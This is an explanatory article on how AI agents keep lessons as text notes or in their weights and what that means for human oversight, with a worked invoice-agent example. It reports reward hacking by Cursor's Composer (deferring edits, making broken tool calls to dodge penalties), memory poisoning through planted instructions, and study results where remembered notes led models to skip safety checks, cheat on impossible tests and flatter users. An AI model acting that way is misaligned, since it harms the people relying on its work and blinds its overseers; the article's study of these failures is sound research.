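# What oversight loses when AI agents store their experience in weights instead of text

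## What is an agent's experience, and where is it stored?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on what they return. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question, an agent opens files, runs searches, fills in forms, looks at the results and tries again if something went wrong. Companies use agents to write software, check documents and handle routine office work. As it works, an agent builds up experience, meaning what it tried, what happened, and where people corrected it.

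That experience helps with the next job only if some of it lasts. The agent can write a lesson in ordinary words and read it later, or developers can train the model on what happened, which stores the lesson in the model's weights, the numbers that drive its behavior. Nobody can directly read a lesson that exists only in weights, so the choice matters to anyone whose job is to check what an agent is doing and why. Most agents in use today learn mainly through text.

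### Weights, context and forgetting

The numbers are the model's weights, and they contain no readable sentences. Each weight controls how strongly one unit of a neural network influences another, and training adjusts the weights until the model responds usefully, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Composer 2.5, a programming model, has 1.04 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

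Developers save a version of the weights, called a checkpoint, then test and release it. After release, the weights of a standard model stay fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes this separation between learning and use: "When the model is learning, users aren't talking to it." As Transformer points out, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights.

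Information specific to the current job has to reach the model another way, through the context, which is the text the model can read while it works. According to Anthropic's guide *Context windows*, this includes the instructions, the conversation so far, documents, tool results and the model's own output. Anthropic's current Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about a dozen novels.

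Some of that output is the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. This text is also part of the context, but on older Claude models Anthropic's servers drop the reasoning from earlier turns. On newer models, they keep it by default.

The model forgets between sessions because running it doesn't change its weights. At each step, it combines those fixed weights with the current context to produce the next bit of text, which then joins the context. If the agent works out that a certain supplier puts the order number in the wrong box, that discovery exists only as text in the context. If the context is cleared, the next session starts from the same weights with none of that text. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic engineers as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".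 *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but has lost it by the next day. Such patients get by with diaries and notebooks, and agents use written notes in much the same way.

Agents can also start forgetting before a session ends. When a context fills up, many systems replace its older parts with a summary (compaction). Mint's *How to handle an AI agent that outgrows its mandate*, an opinion piece, cites research covering 1,323 episodes and seven model families. In that research, agents never broke their constraints while their full text was in context, but after compaction the violation rate rose to 30%.

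The people responsible for an agent have their own ways to follow its work, including monitors and audit logs. A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's reasoning, actions or internal signals and flags problems. An audit log is a lasting record of what the agent did and when. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, each session is an append-only log, so the system adds entries but does not rewrite old ones. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this log as separate from the program that calls the model and from the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent's code runs. Clearing the context does not clear such a log, so a reviewer can look up last Tuesday's session even though the model has no trace of it.

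### Where a lasting lesson can go

Continual learning is the usual name for lasting change after release. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of six posts, has a definition that suits the purpose here. An agent is a continual learner, the sequence proposes, if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", deployment being the period when the agent is in real use. That is more or less a yes-or-no test. How *effective* a continual learner the agent is comes in degrees, and depends on how far it meets three criteria:

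- it constantly undergoes persistent updates during deployment;
- it learns useful new knowledge and capabilities efficiently through those updates;
- it does not lose existing capabilities in the process (researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting).

This definition doesn't require the weights to change, so a file of notes is enough to qualify. Wang (2026) observes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can get better at its job without a new model. According to a Chinese-language account, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Anthropic uses "agent memory" more narrowly, for knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps between sessions, excluding weight changes, learning within a single conversation, and compaction. The wider definition is more useful for oversight because it covers every place where a lesson might end up. The sequence includes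 five such places: the weights, the context window, memory banks, the program around the model, and the tools.

Weights are the hardest of these to update safely, but at least one company updates them frequently. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor retrains its Composer model on the behavior of real users. (SpaceX has owned Cursor since August, and it was renamed Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the system collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into reward signals, and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the updated model if nothing has got noticeably worse. In one comparison, the share of the agent's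 edits that survived in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The same engineers report that Composer picked up a habit nobody intended. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The engineers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. There was no note to delete, because the habit had never been written down as a rule. However, this case only covers learning from users in bulk, and Composer still keeps no memory of an individual session.

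The context window is the weakest place to store a lesson, and how lasting that storage is is a matter of degree. An agent with a million-token context can keep a record of its failed attempts throughout a very long task and use it to do better. Claude's compaction feature extends this by summarizing a conversation so that it can continue past the context limit. In the sequence, this counts as continual learning, but a weaker kind than weight updates that persist indefinitely.

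Agents commonly store their experience as text, in many forms. Programmers keep a file named CLAUDE.md that their coding agent loads at the start of each session. Since November 2026, Google's Gemini has shown users a summary of what it retains about them, which they can edit or delete, according to WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026). Anthropic also offers a process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and stored notes, reorganizes them and fixes mistakes, and saves the result as text. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* reports that developers can apply the changes automatically or review them first.

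*Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a demonstration by the data company Snowflake, follows one such lesson. A sales agent reported 11,450 orders for 2025 instead of 10,891 because it had counted test orders. After a user complained that the number looked too high, a model drafted a possible explanation, and a person who knew the data approved a rule that rows marked "INTERNAL" are test orders and should be excluded. When a different user later asked about the first half of 2026, the agent answered 5,734 without the rule and 5,451, the correct figure, with it. This is a vendor's own test on invented retail data, so it is weak evidence about how well such systems work in general, but it clearly shows that one readable line can correct an agent's answer without any change to the weights.

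A memory bank can also hold opaque memory, which consists of stored vectors or activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A model can reuse these numbers, but a person cannot read them. In *NextMem* (2026), a research system for agents, an encoder compresses text into a much shorter block of vectors, which the model takes in instead of the words. *MemDefrag* (2026), which presents another research system, warns that converting information into such a form may lose some of it or distort its meaning.

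*NextMem* also includes a notation that makes the options easy to compare. Write θ for the weights. Slightly simplified, the model's answer then depends on the following:

| Form of memory | What produces the answer |
|---|---|
| Text | LLM(θ; instructions, task, note) |
| Opaque | LLM(θ; instructions, task, c), where c is the block of vectors |
| Weights | LLM(θ + Δθ; instructions, task) |

In the last row the input contains no memory at all. The lesson is now Δθ, a change to the numbers, and it applies whether or not anyone mentions the subject. (*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, uses the terms token-level, latent and parametric memory for these forms.)

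The program around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, can also hold lessons. It decides when to call the model and what to put in its context. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so they built context resets into the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that this lesson was out of date when the company ran the same harness with a newer model.

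Finally, experience can be stored in an agent's tools. A team that has seen its agent mistype account numbers can give it a lookup function, and the fix will persist across sessions. Developers often connect such functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to outside software. Mint reports that one group of researchers scanned 6,062 tools on 288 verified MCP servers. Lessons stored in tools and scaffolds are usually code, which a programmer can at least read.

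### Supplier K

In a hypothetical example, a company has an agent that processes invoices. The agent first compares each invoice with the purchase order, then does a second check against the warehouse's delivery record, then approves payment. This is close to existing uses. Wisedocs, an Anthropic customer, has agents that verify documents and remember recurring problems between sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that this sped up verification by 30%.

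One afternoon the agent gets through forty invoices from Supplier K. All forty pass both checks. Before the session ends, the agent saves a note:

> Supplier K's invoices always match, so skip the second check under $5,000.

Suppose the company uses a memory system like the one in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. The notes are text files in a folder, and the agent writes to them with the same tools it uses for any other file. Each write appears in the session's record of events. The system also saves every change to a note as a new version, linked to the session that made it. It may delete a version after 30 days, but it always keeps the most recent ones. When the session closes, the context with the forty invoices is gone.

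A week later, a new session begins with the same weights. The system automatically adds a short description of the memory folder to the agent's instructions. The agent opens the folder, finds the note and reads it, which puts the lesson back in context. An invoice from Supplier K arrives for $4,200. Before approving the payment, the agent writes in its chain of thought that the invoice matches the purchase order, that a saved note allows it to skip the second check under $5,000, and that $4,200 is under the limit.

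A finance reviewer reading the agent's notes that month notices the word "always". She looks up the session behind the note and finds the forty invoices. None was for more than $2,000, so nothing the agent saw supports the $5,000 limit. Nobody in the company had approved a policy change either. Mint describes a similar drift in real systems, where a preference mentioned once reappears as something like a standing instruction. The reviewer rewrites the note so that both checks apply to every invoice from Supplier K, and the next session reads her version.

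It was lucky that the reviewer looked, because a note in plain English can still be wrong, or even planted. Invoices come from outside the company, and Anthropic warns that hidden instructions in such material could lead an agent to save malicious text, which later sessions would read as trusted memory. But once she looked, she needed only a few minutes and no technical skill to find out what the agent had concluded, what it had based that on, and which invoices the rule would affect.

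Now suppose the company trains the model on the agent's past sessions, and the habit of skipping the check is stored in the weights. Someone then deletes the old notes because the agent works just as well without them. Another invoice from Supplier K arrives, for $4,600. The agent compares it with the purchase order and approves it. The memory folder is empty, and the chain of thought records only that the invoice matches. What can the reviewer still find out about the habit without the note?

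## How does experience get from text into weights?

How the habit got into the weights partly determines what the reviewer can still find out. The most direct method is context distillation, which trains the model to act without the note as it already does with it. This is one kind of consolidation, which means training a model on its experience so that it behaves without its notes as if it had them. Other methods need no note and train on recorded actions, users' replies or a numerical score.

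### Context distillation, step by step

Developers start with two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, gets the note in its context. The other copy, the student, gets the same task without the note. Training then goes like this:

1. The teacher reads the note and an invoice, and assigns a probability to each possible response.
2. The student reads only the invoice and assigns its own probabilities.
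3. A program measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to narrow the gap and moves on to the next invoice. The teacher's weights stay the same.
5. When the gap is small enough, the company puts the student to work without the note.

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Training looks for the weights that minimize

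KL( p_old(· | note, x) ‖ p_new(· | x) )

on average over the inputs x. Here p_old is the model before training, p_new is the model in training, and the dot stands for every possible response.

Suppose the invoice agent skips the second check with probability 0.9 when it has the note, and with probability 0.1 when it doesn't. The divergence at the start is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76 nats,

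where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. When the student's probability of skipping reaches 0.5, the divergence is down to 0.37. At 0.8 it is 0.04, and at 0.9 it is zero. The pull on the weights also fades along the way. If z is the student's log-odds of skipping, the slope of the divergence with respect to z is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which starts at −0.8 and ends at 0. A real response is many tokens long, so the program repeats this comparison at every token and takes the average.

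The formula averages over inputs the developers choose, and their choice affects what the student learns. The note covers only Supplier K's invoices under $5,000. If the training set also includes larger invoices and invoices from other suppliers, the teacher will still run both checks on those, and the objective will train the student to do the same. If the set contains only small invoices from Supplier K, the objective has no term for any other case, so the student could start skipping checks on all invoices without hurting its training score.

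*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both credit the idea to Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022. Researchers have since changed how the student model is trained, largely because agents do long tasks in which one mistake leads to another.

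### Learning from the student's own attempts

Earlier versions trained the student on responses that the teacher had written. Once deployed, however, the student has to continue from its own text, including mistakes that did not appear in its training data. In Ye and colleagues' method, the student writes the response without the note, and the teacher, which has the note, then gives its own probabilities for each token. Researchers call this on-policy training.

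They also turned the divergence around, to KL(p_new ‖ p_old). The original direction heavily penalizes a student that neglects anything the teacher might do. The reverse direction penalizes a student for doing things the teacher rarely would, so the student can settle on the teacher's most likely behavior and ignore the rest. (With the invoice numbers above, both directions happen to give 1.76.)

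Ye and colleagues tried this on a model's own experience. The model worked through problems and wrote down lessons without seeing the correct answers, and the researchers joined the lessons into one long context and distilled it. One test was Frozen Lake, a game in which the player must work out the rules while crossing a grid without falling into holes. A model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 6.3% of the test maps unaided and 31.4% with the best-scoring lessons in its context. With no lessons in its context, it solved 38.3% after on-policy distillation and 35.2% after the older method. On math problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.0% unaided, 79.0% with lessons in its context, and 80.9% after on-policy distillation. When the researchers picked the lessons at random, the distilled model solved only 26.5% of the Frozen Lake maps, still more than the 20.2% that the undistilled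 model solved with such lessons in its context.

The trained models did better without their notes than the untrained models did with them. That gives a company a practical reason to clear the memory folder, since notes also take up context and cost money to process. The same method works on standing instructions. An instruction written for medical questions raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 59.4% to 66.4%, and after distillation the model scored 76.3% without the instruction.

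On-policy training works poorly when the behavior is new to the student. Hao and colleagues picked out math problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, although it did much better with a lesson in its context. Training on the student's own attempts barely helped, while training on the teacher's responses helped a lot. This is because the teacher can only correct text that the student produces, so training has little to reinforce if the student never begins the new behavior. The invoice agent already skips the check one time in ten, so 128 attempts would contain about 13 skips, which is plenty for training to reinforce.

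The proposed remedy is to find the stretch where the student went wrong, have the teacher rewrite only that stretch, and train on the rewritten part. This method beat the strongest alternatives by 7.46% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, and by 5.60% on WebShop, a simulated online store. It also changed fewer of the weights, and by smaller amounts.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar method in a commercial product. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, the model might call a nonexistent tool once. Developers insert a hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, and use the hinted model as the teacher for that turn alone. Cursor applied this method to tool errors, coding style and communication during the main training run, before release, but not to live sessions.

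*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that trains a model on experience from live use. The user's side records what the agent did and the text feedback it received. The developer's server turns these records into written lessons, distills the lessons into the weights, and deploys the new model to gather more records. The loop uses no reward scores or human labels, and the researchers did not select the best lessons for training. On Frozen Lake, the share of solved maps rose over successive rounds, and by the third round the average response was about 70% of its original length.

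### Routes that need no written lesson

Fine-tuning on action traces is simpler than any of this. A trace records what an agent saw and did, and training raises the probability of each recorded action given what came before it. Suppose the company trains on the weeks of sessions that followed the Supplier K note, in which the agent approved small invoices right after the purchase-order match. The model learns to do the same, even if the developers remove the note from the training data, because it learns the habit from many examples and doesn't need a stated rule.

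A model can also write its own training data and then train on it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), by Zweiger and colleagues in June 2025, is the best-known system of this kind, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). An invoice agent working this way might turn its one-line note into fifty practice questions about Supplier K. A reviewer could read those questions, but they would be the model's paraphrase of the lesson, and any error in the paraphrase would also go into the weights.

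More recent work leaves out the training data. The Rio Times reports that in November 2026, Fan, Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, graded answers to math problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model edited its weights directly, and its best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, it withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported for that setup. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

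Agents can also learn from users' replies. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent while people use it. A second model, the judge, reads each reply and votes on whether the agent's last action was good, bad or neutral. If the reply also contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a short hint. Training then moves the model's predictions without the hint closer to its predictions with the hint in context, a method called distillation. The system also trains on an ordinary reward based on the votes, because many replies, like a plain "thanks", contain nothing to turn into a hint.

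In the test, another language model simulated three users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The measure was how many sessions it took before the agent met a user's preference in its first response three times running. When the agent used one model for all three users, this took 10.3 sessions on average, against 14.5 and 14.9 for two systems that store memories outside the weights. With a separate model for each user, it took 15.0 sessions, about the same as the 15.1 for both memory systems. With hints but no reward, it took about 29 sessions in either arrangement.

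The shared arrangement learned fastest, but it is also harder to inspect. The simulated student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, and training put the student's preference into the same weights that served the teaching assistant and the teacher. A memory system could have kept that preference in a file under the student's name.

Cursor's real-time training of Composer moves furthest from text because it works from reward signals. Its short, five-hour cycle matters because the data should come from the same model version that the update will change. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

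Besides putting off risky edits, Composer learned another unwanted habit, which was to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers had been discarding examples with broken calls, so Composer avoided a penalty by making them. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

| Route | What the model trains on | Where the lesson exists in words |
|---|---|---|
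| Context distillation | Probabilities from the same model with a note | In the note |
| Action traces | Recorded actions | Possibly nowhere |
| Self-written data (SEAL) | Text the model wrote for itself | In the training text |
| User replies (OpenClaw-RL) | Votes and hints | In the hints, when a reply contained a correction |
| Production rewards (Composer) | Scores based on users' behavior | Nowhere |

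### ENGRAM: deciding when the notes can go

After training, a company still has to decide whether the agent can work without its notes. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system that separates this decision from the choice of what to train on. It sorts an agent's stored experience by skill, such as choosing the right product options in an online store. Each record contains the task and the conditions under which it applies, the actions taken, the outcome and the source.

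An admission gate decides which skills enter training. It admits a skill that the agent already performs well enough across enough records, if the agent has not trained on the skill before or has improved since doing so. It also admits a skill if the store holds at least two successful records from a stronger model that demonstrated it, which lets the agent train on things it cannot already do. The gate counts records, not separate demonstrations, so two records from a single episode can be enough.

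ENGRAM then trains a LoRA adapter, a small, separable set of added weights, while the main weights stay fixed. The adapter learns to reproduce the recorded actions with the relevant notes still in the prompt. Unlike context distillation, this training does not push the model to work without notes. The release gate tests whether it can work without them.

The release gate uses probes, which are test cases set aside from successful records. Let W be the share of probes that the trained model gets right *without* notes, and M the share that the original model gets right *with* notes. ENGRAM releases a skill's records only if the skill contributed usable training examples, at least one probe exists, and

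W − M ≥ δ and W > α.

The margin δ can be slightly negative, which allows a small drop in performance compared with using the notes. The floor α prevents release when both versions do badly. After a release, the adapter handles that skill without notes, and most of the skill's records move to an archive that the agent cannot search. If a skill fails, its records stay available.

Across six benchmarks, the full system scored 3.1 to 8.4 percentage points higher than a version with the same notes but unchanged weights. On ALFWorld, it succeeded in 90.3% of tasks, against 82.1% with notes alone. After training, the model succeeded in 85.1% of tasks with the notes for every skill switched off, so some of the notes were still useful.

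The researchers tested the release gate itself on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The store held 600 records across five skills, and three of the skills passed. Of the other two, one did worse than the original model with its notes, and the other beat that model but fell below the absolute floor. The researchers then compared four policies with the same trained model. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

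| Policy | F1 | Records the agent can still search |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 71.1 | 600 |
| Release after the gate's test | 70.9 | 269 |
| Release the same number at random | 67.6 | 269 |
| Release right after training | 66.8 | 13 |

The gate took 331 records out of the agent's reach and lowered performance by 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 0.2. Releasing everything straight after training lowered performance by 4.3 points. This is good evidence that testing before release works better than trusting the training, at least for one model on one set of questions.

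Individual decisions can depend on only a few answers, though. One record, about an actor who appeared in both *D.C. Cab* and *Barney Miller*, belonged to a skill with five probes. After the first round of training, the trained model got two right without notes and the original model got four right with them, so ENGRAM kept the record. After the second round, the scores were three and two, and ENGRAM released it. The trained model had gained one correct answer, while the original model's score had dropped by two even though its weights had not changed. A model with a 50% chance of answering each probe correctly would get three or more out of five right half the time.

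A separate run on WebShop also calls for some caution, because ENGRAM completed 47 of 100 shopping goals and the original model completed 44. Fourteen tasks went from failure to success and eleven from success to failure, a difference that chance could easily produce. ENGRAM's success rate on WebShop in the main comparison was 83.4%.

### Supplier K at the release gate

Suppose the invoice company installs a gate like ENGRAM's, with δ = −0.05 and α = 0.50. The skill is "approve invoices", and all the stored records happen to involve Supplier K. The company sets aside 20 probes, all for amounts under $2,000. The recorded action is to approve the invoice at once if it matches the purchase order and to send it back if it doesn't.

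The original model with its notes matches the record on 16 of 20 probes, so M = 0.80. The trained model without notes matches on 17, so W = 0.85. The difference, W − M, is +0.05, which is above the −0.05 threshold, and W is above the floor. The gate therefore releases the records, and the agent can no longer look up the Supplier K note. If the trained model had matched on only 14 probes, the difference would have been −0.10 and the gate would have kept the note.

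This training could have produced Adapter A, which learned to skip the second check for small invoices from Supplier K, or Adapter B, which learned to skip it for everybody.

| | Score on the 20 probes | $40,000 invoice from a new supplier | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the note | 16 | Runs both checks | (comparison) |
| Adapter A, no note | 17 | Runs both checks | Release |
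| Adapter B, no note | 17 | Skips the second check | Release |

Both adapters pass with the same score because no probe involves another supplier. ENGRAM limits where an adapter applies with a routing step that matches each request to a skill and loads only the adapter approved for that skill. But an invoice from a new supplier matches the same skill, so it goes to the same adapter. Adding probes from other suppliers would catch adapter B, but someone at the company would have to think of this particular habit in advance.

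An adapter can even fail the gate because it is cautious. On tasks with several steps, ENGRAM's probes measure how often the adapter's action matches the recorded one. If an adapter ran the delivery check for every matching invoice, its action would differ from the record each time, and the notes would stay. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more than one action can be valid, so they test complete tasks separately. They also state in their ethics statement that passing the gate does not establish safety, factual reliability or privacy.

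### What can drop out on the way

A lesson goes through several steps between the original session and the finished weights, and it can lose its source, date, scope or reasons at any of them. The losses begin when the lesson is written. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to adapt a program to a new version of a software library. The agent replaces an outdated function everywhere, breaks something else, undoes the change, and finally adds a small local fix that passes every test. To make the experience reusable, developers remove incidental details and then separate the general debugging strategy from the specifics of that program. This is sensible for helping with the next program, but it can remove the failed attempt that explains why changes should be kept local.

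Dong and colleagues' system makes some of these cuts automatically. When the model writes lessons, the system keeps the final answer and deletes the reasoning. It cuts off text beyond 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, depending on the format. One of its two formats also drops any line that doesn't begin with a fixed label, and has no required field for a date or a source. If the Supplier K note had gone through such a process, the fact that none of the forty invoices was above $2,000 could easily have been lost before training began.

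Mixing lessons during training makes their source harder to recover. Dong and colleagues build ten collections of lessons from the same sessions and draw one at random for each training example. The resulting weight change combines the effects of many lessons on many examples, and no separate part of it belongs to any single session.

ENGRAM records the source and outcome of each experience and uses them to decide what to train on, but neither carries over into the weights. The training formula contains only the task, the retrieved notes and the action to imitate, so the adapter learns the action with no label for who demonstrated it or when. Release then removes the agent's access to most of the readable records. ENGRAM archives them, so a person can still consult them, but a company that only wants to save storage could delete them.

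### How far companies use these methods

As of late 2026, distilling an agent's own notes into its weights is mainly a research technique. Most of the experiments described here used models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on games, math problems and standard benchmarks, and OpenClaw-RL's agents were trained by simulated users. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviewed 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. It sorted the papers on memory into work on the context and work on external stores, and discussed memory in the weights without giving it a separate label. The lack of a label is only weak evidence that this line of research is small, since each paper was labeled only by its main contribution.

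Training on production data is further along. Cursor has retrained Composer on its users' behavior, and other companies can now buy some of what they need to do the same. On November 17, Microsoft added reinforcement learning on a customer's own data to Foundry, its platform for building and running agents (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*). Microsoft supplies the computing power. A related feature, still in preview, lets a customer's experts rate and comment on the recorded steps of an agent's work, and their comments are used in the next round of improvements. For example, a finance reviewer could write "always run the second check" beside an approved invoice.

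## What can an overseer do with a written note that cannot be done with a weight change?

Without the note, the finance reviewer still has the invoices and a log of what the agent did with them, but no sentence that explains the approvals. Some researchers think that losses like hers will weaken the oversight of AI agents in general. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

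1. People who oversee an agent rely on reading what it has learned.
2. Consolidation keeps a lesson's effect on the agent's behavior but takes the text out of use.
3. No available method reads that effect from the weights as reliably as a person reads a note.
4. So when lessons move into the weights, oversight is lost.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, makes the most developed case for this view in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026). The report draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities. It covers five sources of evidence about a model: its behavior, its chain of thought, its internal activations, its memory, and training that makes it more honest. For each, it examines which properties overseers depend on and how those properties might disappear.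 Memory is useful to overseers now because systems store it as text. In an online summary of the report, Taylor warns that future systems might store vectors instead, or keep updating their weights between sessions, and that such changes could undermine oversight. Taylor recommends that developers keep memory in text where possible, and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behavior.

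The report rates each threat on two scales. Likelihood is the chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research, and "likely" means 55 to 75%. Severity is how badly the problem would damage one source of evidence if it arose. The top grade, "extremely high", means substantial damage with no clear fallback. These ratings are forecasts based on the researchers' own judgment.

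According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing oversight techniques largely work well on current systems. In December, however, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch bad behavior were weakening, some faster than expected. That finding is about monitoring in general and isn't specific to memory.

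Experiments already support the premise about consolidation. Ye and colleagues' trained models did better without their written lessons than untrained models did with them, and ENGRAM removed an agent's access to more than half of its records with almost no loss in performance. A company can archive the old notes, but editing them won't affect the agent, because it no longer reads them.

The premise about reading weights also holds for now. Taylor describes white-box methods, which examine a model's weights or activations, as a promising backstop, but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Taylor adds that researchers can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it, but find it much harder to catch behavior the model doesn't know about, such as misbehavior that appears only under certain conditions. A habit of skipping one check for one supplier could easily be behavior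 of that kind.

The conclusion is too broad, because the reviewer can still watch what the agent does. Taylor and colleagues treat this as a minimum level of oversight that works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Approving a $4,600 invoice wouldn't stand out, because it looks like hundreds of legitimate approvals. The reviewer can no longer inspect the rule directly, and how much that matters depends on what she could do with the rule if she could read it.

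### Six operations on one lesson

| Operation | On the Supplier K note | On the trained habit |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the file | Watch the agent, or test it, and infer the rule |
| Search | Look for "skip" or "second check" in every note | Run test invoices until one sets off the habit |
| Trace to a source | Follow the link to the session behind the note | Look up which sessions went into training |
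| Correct | Rewrite the line | Train again and test the result |
| Delete | Remove the file | Restore an older checkpoint or unload an adapter |
| Limit to one situation | Add a condition to the line | Train on contrasting cases and test the boundaries |

Reading the note lets the reviewer find a problem before it causes harm. She could have questioned the $5,000 limit before an invoice above $2,000 arrived. With the trained habit, she has to wait for the agent to approve such an invoice or send it one as a test.

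She can also search the whole folder in seconds for any note that tells the agent to skip a control, although she might miss one with unusual wording. Testing the agent's behavior is much less direct. If the company has 800 suppliers and she sends the agent one test invoice from each of 50 picked at random, the chance that Supplier K is among them is about 6%. A program could test all 800, but someone would first have to suspect that the agent was skipping this particular check, and the habit might also depend on the invoice amount.

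An overseer can only roughly trace a habit in the weights to its source. The company's training records might list the session with the forty invoices, but they would also list thousands of others, with nothing to mark which ones produced the habit.

The finance reviewer only had to rewrite one line to make a correction. Developers can also correct a trained habit, as Cursor's engineers did with Composer's broken tool calls, but they have to change the reward and train the model again.

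An overseer can also delete a trained habit, but not without removing other lessons. Restoring an older checkpoint erases everything the agent has learned since. If the company keeps its invoice lessons in a separate adapter, unloading the adapter also erases what the agent learned about currencies, duplicate invoices and missing order numbers.

Many of the usual safeguards for memory depend on lessons being separate items. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists several: restrict what an agent may write, label how far to trust each entry, set expiry dates, keep users' memories apart, and require a review before anything becomes permanent. A company could set the Supplier K note to expire after 90 days, but it can't set an expiry date for one habit among many in the same weights. It could still keep users apart by training a separate adapter for each of them.

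Opaque memory falls between written notes and weight changes. A company can delete a stored block of vectors or restrict which agent may load it, but cannot read it. Reading and searching have no real equivalent in the weights today. The other four operations are possible, but they are slower and affect more than the lesson in question.

### When a note is a poor guide to behavior

All of this assumes that a note's wording is a good guide to what the agent will do with it. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless notes can lead to harmful acts. It compared how five Claude models and GPT-5.6 behaved in new sessions with and without memory of an earlier, harmless session.

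In the main experiment, an agent worked on a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and asked the user for confirmation. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the job and wrote itself a note. Each model went through 120 such sessions, covering 20 chores and six versions of the reply. The researchers then loaded a note into a new session with a much more serious task, in which the agent could discover a problem by looking around or running a check. A judge model gave the chores a median stakes rating of 2 out of 10 and the later tasks a median of 9.

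Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of cases, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35 to 58%. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The chores all involved code, but the notes were about as harmful in everyday tasks as in coding ones.

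Other harmless requests had similar effects:

| What happened in the first session | What went wrong later | Model | Without memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user was upset and asked for kindness | The agent preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| The user had suffered from feedback that missed errors | The agent found flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
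| The agent correctly updated outdated software tests | The agent cheated on coding tasks | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |

The coding tasks in the last row come from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the Claude models, barely changed on these tasks, going from 18% to 19%. But it still showed the general problem elsewhere. After writing notes about a user's wish for stricter feedback, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments.

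The researchers explain these failures by comparing three sets of situations:

- sc(H): those in which the original experience H justifies the behavior;
- sc(m): those covered by the wording of the memory m;
- sc_π(m): those in which the agent, π, actually acts on the memory.

The Supplier K note allows more than the forty invoices behind it justify. If the agent skips the check on a $4,200 invoice from Supplier K, it is following a note that was too broad when it was written, which the researchers call write-time overgeneralization. If it skips the check on a $900 invoice from Supplier L, it is applying the note beyond its wording, which they call read-time overgeneralization.

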